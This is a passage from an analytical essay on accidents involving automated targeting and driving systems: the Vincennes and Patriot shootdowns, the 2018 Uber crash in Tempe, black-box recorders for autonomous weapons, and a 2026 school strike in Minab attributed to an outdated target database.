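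Investigators could reconstruct which buttons ordinary console operators had pressed, but they could not extract data from the system that ran the command displays. They therefore could not establish what Captain Rogers, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer had done at their consoles, although these three people's use of the displays mattered most.

### What followed from the finding

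The senior officers who reviewed the US Department of Defense report disagreed about whether the altitude error had caused the launch. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack. He also argued that, without the F-14 label, the crew would have continued to treat the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile".

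Rogers did respond to evidence, although Crowe may be right about an aircraft that nobody could identify. At 20 miles, Rogers rejected the air-warfare adviser's request to fire because the ship had detected no electronic emissions that would support the F-14 identification, so he might also have delayed if he had learned that the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computers had been his only source of information.

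Crist gave the adviser a letter of censure for passing on the altitude without checking it. A text panel directly in front of the adviser would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them," referring to the operators who had made the reports. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, partly because the adviser's conduct was not culpable and partly because such letters are supposed to be private and this one could not be. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor would face disciplinary action.

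The inquiry treated the equipment just as leniently. Crowe said that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he asked for the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the IFF device follow the selected aircraft. These requests amount to criticism of the design, since a system can work as designed and still make an error likely. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* had reported earlier, from leaked findings, that the operators were being blamed and Aegis was not. In the end, neither was officially blamed, and Crowe assigned the main responsibility to Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

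In 1996, eight years after a detailed reconstruction of the incident, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. According to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, the United States paid without admitting legal liability.

### The Tornado and the missile rules

On the Vincennes, the computers had the right data but people gave the captain the wrong information, whereas with Patriot the computer made the wrong classification. Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can attack aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles aimed at their radar.

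Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. Patriot identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria when it began its descent.

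The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF request and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire. The Board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and neglected both the specific threats from Iraq and how to recognise false alarms.

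The battery could request an encrypted identification reply, in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, most likely a power failure, and the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any request during the mission. If a power failure disabled the entire transponder, the Tornado would not have answered a Mode 1 request either, so the missing codes may have mattered less than their place in the Board's list suggests.

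The Tornado's crew probably didn't know that anything was wrong. The navigator had checked the switches, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Crews had procedures for flying home without IFF, but they could follow them only if they knew it had failed. According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), another Patriot battery first heard that the two dead airmen were at fault. The Board later concluded that the navigator had not switched off the IFF, accidentally or deliberately.

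The Patriot crew also lacked their communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a fuller picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working IFF.

A US panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), found similar weaknesses across the Patriot force. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between air-defence systems were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the system faced nine ballistic missiles among about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

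With those numbers, a rare error could make up a large share of Patriot's engagements. US batteries made 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. They shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition flights, but 18% of their engagements were mistakes. If there had been 410 flights and the same error rate, the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down would have been 0.02, and nearly every engagement would have been correct. To judge how much to trust the missile symbol, a crew needs to know both the system's error rate and how many friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

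### The F/A-18, eleven days later

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

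On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were flying past Karbala in central Iraq, on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's finding that a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. Each report made the others more convincing, and the operators grew "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

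The officer directing the battle then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready, and the missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command's summary, as the Post reported it, says the command centre ordered the launch. The difference matters for assigning blame, because the officer either decided to shoot or started an attack by mistake.

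As a safeguard after the first accident, commanders added a step for people to complete, but they did not change what the software would do once that step was complete. The safeguard therefore contributed to the second accident.

The records of this case are much poorer. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators had mistaken a plane for a missile. Hawley attributes the false missile track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown, wrote that none of its electronic data recorders was working and that an accurate reconstruction was nearly impossible. Soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down and spares were scarce.

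Riggs relied partly on unnamed sources and got at least one detail wrong, reporting that the Tornado had appeared as a ballistic or cruise missile. But the claim about missing data is consistent with the Defense Science Board's remark that there was often "insufficient data" to establish the exact causes of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents. The Vincennes tapes were far more informative than the Patriot data, although they were recorded 15 years earlier.

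### What a real-time explanation could have changed

On the Vincennes, the most useful explanation would have been one for the F-14 label, which the large screen showed without the evidence for it. An added line such as "entered by operator; one Mode II reply, not repeated" might have led Rogers to ask how reliable the identification was. The altitude trend that Crowe wanted on the screen would have contradicted the reports of a descent without anyone having to look at another console, though it would not have explained the label.

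Neither would have been certain to work. The adviser didn't look at the correct altitude in front of him, and Rogers had his display set to the gunboats. The coordinator kept reporting a descent and was shouting by the end, so the crew would have had to weigh anything a display showed against the word of a confident colleague.

Clearer warnings might have helped the airliner's crew. The ship's warnings generally gave the aircraft's course, speed or position, and Fogarty found that they did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. He proposed that future warnings quote the aircraft's Mode III code, so that a pilot who heard "6760" would know at once that the warning was for Flight 655. But he also thought the pilot was probably too busy to be listening on the emergency frequency.

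Patriot's software followed explicit rules, so it could have given the crew that shot down the Tornado a short, accurate explanation: "Flight profile fits a worldwide list of missiles. No Mode 4 reply. Mode 1 codes not loaded." The crew would have learned that the missile classification rested partly on a missing reply and that they had no second way to request one. They might have waited a few seconds longer to see whether the flight path changed, at the risk that the track was a real missile aimed at them.

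Patriot already displayed a kind of explanation when it mislabelled the F/A-18 as a missile. Riggs's sources said that the missile symbol came with a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact point on the battery itself and an indication that several batteries were tracking the same missile. All of this made the false label look better supported, but the launch and impact points came from the same faulty track as the label and were no more reliable.

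The crew needed information that could show the label was wrong. By the same account, a tab on the display would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check it. About 100 miles to the south, officers at another battery saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change to a missile. They had more time, examined the flight data and held fire despite an order to launch. Designers should therefore put the speed beside the symbol, where a crew with only a few seconds will see it. A warning that the launchers would fire as soon as they were ready might have helped even more.

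The two cases offer opposite lessons about automation bias. Rogers would have done better to rely on the computer's data instead of the crew's reports, and the Patriot crews to doubt the computer. Simply telling operators to trust the system more, or less, would therefore have made one of these errors more likely. Operators need to know whether an output is a measurement, like the altitude on the Vincennes, or a conclusion, like the missile symbol on Patriot, which measurements could have disproved.

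### Who answered for the Patriot errors

The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US investigators had found no negligence in the shootdown and that the Army had neither charged nor disciplined anyone. US officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, which put the decisive failure in the British aircraft. The British Board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. Both accounts can be accurate, since a working transponder would have prevented the attack and narrower missile criteria probably would have too.

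Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the British findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame, as with most aircraft accidents. That is a reasonable description of the evidence, but it makes it easy for each of the people and organisations involved to point to the other seven factors on the list.

In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, because it found there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want the soldiers punished either, but he had told Riggs that the Army should have warned pilots that its radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

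Institutions did make changes. The British recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control over Patriot, with new software, displays and training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reported that the Army was testing software meant to fix many of the problems from Iraq. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot works in lower, more cluttered airspace, where misidentification is more likely. Ten years after that paper, Hawley thought the Army had still not fully grasped what this difference meant. More recently, the Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US jet over the Red Sea. An inquiry described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* found that the captain had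 "low situational awareness" at the time and that the crew could not help the captain regain it.

The people who designed and bought Patriot had the most time to prevent the errors. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that it could misclassify aircraft and missiles, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and operators' training did not cover the warnings. A unit in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines. Developers and commanders therefore had evidence of the fault in time to act on it, yet an Army board criticised the training most bluntly, saying that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews who had received so little.

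*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, traces errors like these to procurement. If operators can give feedback only in the final tests, it is too late to change the basic design, and confusing displays go into service. It is also hard to hold anyone to account, because the people who made the important choices may have left years before the accident. The Board said that Patriot's missile criteria were too broad for Iraq, but its published summary doesn't name who chose them or who decided to keep them for the invasion.

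## The 2018 Uber crash and the case for recorders in autonomous systems

The published findings on the Patriot shootdowns contain little about what the software computed from one second to the next. Investigators published that kind of record for a civilian accident in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car worked much like a targeting system. Its software detected objects, classified them and used the classes to decide what to do, and a person was responsible for stepping in if it went wrong.

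The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software computed in the last few seconds before the collision.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo, was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking down. The car's radar and its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, both detected Herzberg.

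| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Assigned class | Predicted path | System action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None | No response |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | No response |
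| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's path | Can no longer steer around it; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

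Vasquez took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but the software kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the road. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the design rules that caused this. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a "goal" that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's positions from before the change.

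At 2.6 seconds before impact, the software had been tracking Herzberg for three seconds. But it had just reclassified her as a "bicycle", which left it with only one position and no way to calculate movement. A tenth of a second later it had a little history again, but someone walking covers only about 14 centimetres in that time, too little to indicate much about direction. The software assigned bicycles the goal of following their lane, and it predicted that this one would pass on the left.

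Classifying her correctly as a pedestrian might not have saved her. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people also cross away from crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

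The delay in braking was also deliberate. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking very suddenly. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Vasquez got no alert when the delay began. After that second, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

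The delay probably mattered less than it seems to. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. At 43 mph (19.3 metres per second), stopping at Uber's braking limit takes

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ metres}$$

Full braking at that moment would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching full force would have taken 1.4 seconds. With that limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph even without the delay. The software had already lost far more time in the previous four seconds, when it detected her but kept predicting that she would stay out of the way.

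### What the logs explained

Uber gave the NTSB its data from the whole trip and, on request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Investigators built the timeline from these and used the design rules to explain each step. They checked the car's speed and movements against separate recording modules that Volvo had installed. Vasquez told them she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes. A camera facing her showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes, and streaming companies' records showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip.

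Much of this evidence came from the company under investigation. The group behind the automation report consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a Volvo director. The NTSB could use Volvo's modules to independently check the car's movements, but not the classes that Uber's software had assigned.

Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with that braking switched on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with software from six months later and found that the car would have classed Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time.

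Uber's result is good evidence for the new software but weaker evidence about what caused the crash, because Uber had changed several things at once. Running the original software on the recorded data, with only the rule about discarding earlier positions removed, would have shown how much that rule contributed. The NTSB's report describes no such test.

Saliency maps would have added little to the NTSB's account of the crash. A map for the "bicycle" label at 2.6 seconds would probably have highlighted the bicycle Herzberg was pushing, and the label would have looked reasonable. The fatal error was in what the software did next with the label. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, observe that most research on explainable AI deals with a single network or even a single neuron, and that only a handful of studies try to explain a whole system such as a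 self-driving car. At Tempe, investigators needed to see how the parts of the system affected each other.

But the logs don't show why the classifier never settled on "pedestrian". Masking parts of the lidar data and rerunning the classifier might have revealed the reason. Perhaps the bicycle hid the shape of Herzberg's legs, or the classifier's training data included few people pushing bicycles. Uber's developers would have wanted to know, but the NTSB didn't need to, because it expected a system still in development to misclassify things and faulted Uber for having so little in place to catch the errors.

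Vasquez had almost no real-time information. While the car was moving, the tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it, and the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. A tone with no explanation might have been enough if it had sounded when the classes began to switch, 3.8 seconds before impact. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under maximum braking, which would have left Vasquez 1.7 seconds to look up and react. But Uber would first have needed to find out how often classes switch harmlessly, since drivers soon ignore frequent false alarms.

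### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers and its failure to address "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing further down.

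The evidence against Uber was extensive. Its self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the video, and couldn't say how often it had. In ten months it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules, and it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her a performance award in late 2017.

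Prosecutors made their decision about Uber more than eight months before the NTSB published its report. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. In the same letter, Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

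Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Billeaud (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, reports that the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completes the probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber should share the blame because, with only one person in the car, a crash was just a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

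The NTSB's evidence gives the lawyer's argument some support. The NTSB wrote that research consistently finds people very poor at monitoring machines, and that they get worse at it as the machines improve. A safety agency can treat that finding as a reason to redesign the job, but in a criminal case against the person who held the job, it is at most a reason for a lighter sentence. The NTSB could therefore spread responsibility across a company, a driver, a pedestrian and a state while the courts convicted one person, without contradiction. The NTSB also has no power to assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

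Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona, as Fortune (2019) reported. It also changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, removed the braking delay and put a second person back in each car. Nobody at Uber who had chosen the old software rules faced charges.

Detailed records didn't settle every dispute about Vasquez either. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The camera showed which way she was looking but not what was on the screen. She pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the two accounts.

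### Black boxes for robots

Uber's car held so much data because it was a test vehicle. Uber had removed a row of seats to make room for computers and other equipment, and its engineers wanted the recordings to improve the software. A finished product needn't keep this data. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that all robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. It argued that investigators need such a record to discover why a robot caused an accident, and that nobody can establish accountability without it.

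*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applies the idea to robots with an "ethical governor", a component that makes ethical judgements about the robot's actions. It argues that recording the governor's internal states would let an investigator discover "exactly why" the robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible if the governor follows written rules, as Uber's path predictor did, but far too hopeful if it is a neural network, because nobody can read a neural network's internal states.

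*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft specification for robots that interact with people. Each record has a date and time and can hold sensor readings, camera frames, user commands, the movement the software specified and the movement that resulted. It can also hold a decision and the reason for it. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect how the robot behaves. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

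The draft makes almost all of the robot's operational data optional, including decisions and reasons. A manufacturer could therefore comply with a recorder that stores little more than the time. Each record ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents to reveal accidental damage. Someone who altered a record on purpose could calculate a new checksum, so a recorder used in a criminal investigation would need a digital signature as well.

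The length of the recording also matters. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would have captured everything in the table of the Tempe crash, but missed most of Vasquez's 23 glances and the 26.5 seconds she spent looking down when the car was on the same stretch of road 23 minutes earlier. The evidence about Uber's safety culture was in personnel files and policies, which no recorder in a car would contain.

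The IEEE 7001 standard, which scores transparency separately for each group of people, also covers some of those documents. The table gives the levels for robots from the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe. The levels for lawyers and expert witnesses come from its worked examples.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators | Lawyers and expert witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves | A recording of the robot's surroundings | Certified quality management |
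| 2 | An interactive guide or simulation | A timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements | An ethical risk assessment |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions | Processes for ethical governance |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions | Complete audit trails for all of the above |

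At level 5, investigators also get tools to help them visualise the log. The levels are cumulative, which can produce odd scores. Uber logged its software's decisions and supplied a playback, but the car would reach only level 2 if its log followed no published standard. Lawyers would have found much less, because Uber couldn't say how often it checked its drivers' videos and so didn't have a complete audit trail.

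The levels for users are less helpful to someone with seconds to decide, because "Why did you just do that?" asks about an action that has already happened. A higher score for users doesn't necessarily mean safer use either, since explanations can increase overreliance, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge.

### What a weapon would have to record

The 2022 specification is for social robots, and IEEE 7001 is too general to list the data a recorder must hold. The contents of a weapon's recorder therefore have to be worked out from cases like Tempe and the air-defence shootdowns. For the strike on the pipe truck, investigators would want at least the following.

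| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Sensor frames exactly as the classifier received them | Whether the pipes looked like launch rails; also needed for replay |
| Every class and score, including those the software later replaced | Whether the label was steady or had been "truck" a second earlier |
| Tracked positions, predicted paths and any loss of history | Whether the software was still following the same vehicle |
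| Rules that triggered, delayed or blocked an action | Why the system didn't wait or call off the attack |
| Versions of the model, software, settings and target database | Which system was actually running that evening |
| The operator's display and alerts | What the operator knew when approving the strike |
| The operator's inputs, orders and messages | Who approved the attack, and on what information |
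| Sensor faults and the state of the radio link | Whether anyone could still have stopped the attack |
| Objects the system labelled as targets but nobody attacked | Whether it had mislabelled other trucks |

If a person approves the strike from a control station, the station can store the display, inputs and messages. The sensor frames are harder to keep because a munition that flies into its target destroys its own memory, whereas Uber's car survived with damage to its front end. A recorder tough enough to survive would add weight and cost to a weapon that its makers want to keep light and cheap, and someone would still have to recover it from the enemy's side of the front line.

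The weapon could transmit its records before impact instead. Uncompressed high-definition colour video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 gigabits per second, far more than most small drones could send. The classifier's input, an image 224 pixels square, takes only 1.2 megabits, so a drone might be able to send one each second during an attack, along with the labels and scores. That would preserve the evidence most relevant to the label but lose most of the record of the surroundings.

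But an enemy may be jamming the link, and a transmission can give away the drone's position. The problem is worst for weapons that select their own targets, because armies want them partly for places where radio links fail. The launching unit would have a full record up to release but nothing from the moment when the weapon chose its target. A second drone filming the attack could show what the weapon hit but not how the weapon had classified the target.

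A reusable drone returns with its memory, but it may overwrite the data from a strike during the flight back or on its next mission. The recorder should therefore lock the relevant data whenever the drone fires. This helps only if the army keeps the locked file. Everyone at Tempe knew within minutes that someone had died, but an army may not learn until weeks after a strike that the "launcher" it destroyed was a truck. It would therefore have to keep the records of every strike, including those it believes went well.

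Secrecy makes it harder to share the records that survive. The NTSB could publish the rule that Uber's system treated unknown objects as stationary, which at worst embarrassed the company. If a weapon had the same rule, publishing it would show an enemy how to hide. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency conflicts with security, since hiding how a system works is often the first defence. An army could give cleared investigators the full log and publish only the timeline and the causes, though outsiders would then have to trust the investigators' interpretation of the log.

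An enemy might also recover a recorder from a weapon that failed to explode, and learn where the weapon had flown and what it was searching for. Public-key encryption can reduce this risk. The weapon carries a key that can only encrypt records, and the state that fired it keeps the key that decrypts them. The captured hardware would still contain the classifier, which has to be usable in flight, but the enemy could not read the records. Neither could the truck driver's family or any outside investigator, unless the state chose to decrypt them.

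## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab and the unpublished US inquiry

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to press reports, a US military database still listed the building as a naval facility years after it had become a school. Software that used this entry could have produced an accurate explanation of its output and still repeated the mistake.

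The US military holds the records that could show how the school became a target. It began an inquiry in March and had not published it by late October. Outsiders have had to rely on wreckage, satellite images, witnesses and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, so some parts of the story are much better established than others.

### What outside investigators established

The most detailed findings come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission places the attack between 10:30 and 11:30 am, during the school week. Its investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next door. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor. Shortly afterwards, the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved.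 Organisations that specialise in identifying weapons confirmed that the munition was a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile.

The evidence about the weapon had been weaker in March. TIME (2026) could not verify where the fragments shown by Iran's state broadcaster had come from, though experts thought some were consistent with a Tomahawk. President Trump suggested that another country could have fired the missile, possibly Iran. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* points out that no US official had offered evidence for this. The Pentagon had also published video of US warships firing Tomahawks at Iran that day.

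Nobody has published a final count of the dead. On 11 March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at 175 or more, and Iranian state media gave 168. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, more than 120 of them children, and the UN mission gives 156 as a minimum. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy beside it. A Bloomberg investigation published in September put the toll at more than 150, including 123 children, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026).

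The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Amnesty found that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the compound. The UN mission found no evidence that anyone was still using the school for military purposes. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and so was not damaged by a stray missile or a blast next door.

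This finding matters for explanation because it means the missiles probably worked as designed. Examining the wreckage could show what hit the school, but the error happened earlier, when someone approved the building as a target.

The mission went further and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission based its report on images, analysis of munitions, official Iranian statements and interviews with 73 people. These sources are strong evidence of where the missiles landed but much less direct evidence of what US officials knew. In *UN Report*, Anzalone (2026) quotes the mission as saying that civil society organisations considered outdated intelligence among the "most likely" explanations.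 The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In the replies quoted by Gulf News, they attacked the Human Rights Council, which commissioned the report, but did not dispute any particular piece of evidence.

According to the Reuters story in Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission's report says the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it sufficiently. Neither Anzalone's article nor the UN's own summary in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) mentions a commander. This detail could change the whole account, because an old entry about a building and a recent false report about a person are different errors, and a check that catches one could easily miss the other. The rest of the public evidence points mainly to the old entry.

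### How a school stayed on the target list

The school in Minab was a fixed target, unlike the invented pipe truck. For *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) interviewed former military leaders, who said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one selected in advance. It probably came from a list that the United States has compiled over decades and that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, maintains. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and the former leaders said the site would have been removed if anyone had identified it as a school.

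An analyst apparently used a digital intelligence tool to flag changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

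That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in information. The Pentagon plans to replace it with an automated system called MARS but is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The war also made a low-priority database entry urgent. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority for attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB, had historically put more effort into Iran's missiles and into China and North Korea. Attack priorities can change in a day, but checking all the neglected entries they affect takes much longer.

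The imagery was seven years old, according to New York Times reporting that The Decoder cites. That dates it to about early 2019, the year in which the analyst noticed the changes. If both dates are right, the old images might already have shown signs of a school, which would mean that their age was not the whole problem. This is only an inference from two approximate dates. Albergotti writes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared newer images with older ones.

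Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, which should have given them another chance to catch the error. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone did. Another procedure, called target vetting, checks the intelligence behind a target but is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

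Several reviews offer less protection than they seem to if they all depend on the same database entry. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of missing an error. If they work from separate evidence, all three will miss it about once in a thousand cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they all rely on the same entry and the same old image, the second and third reviewers add very little, because whatever misled the first will probably mislead them too.

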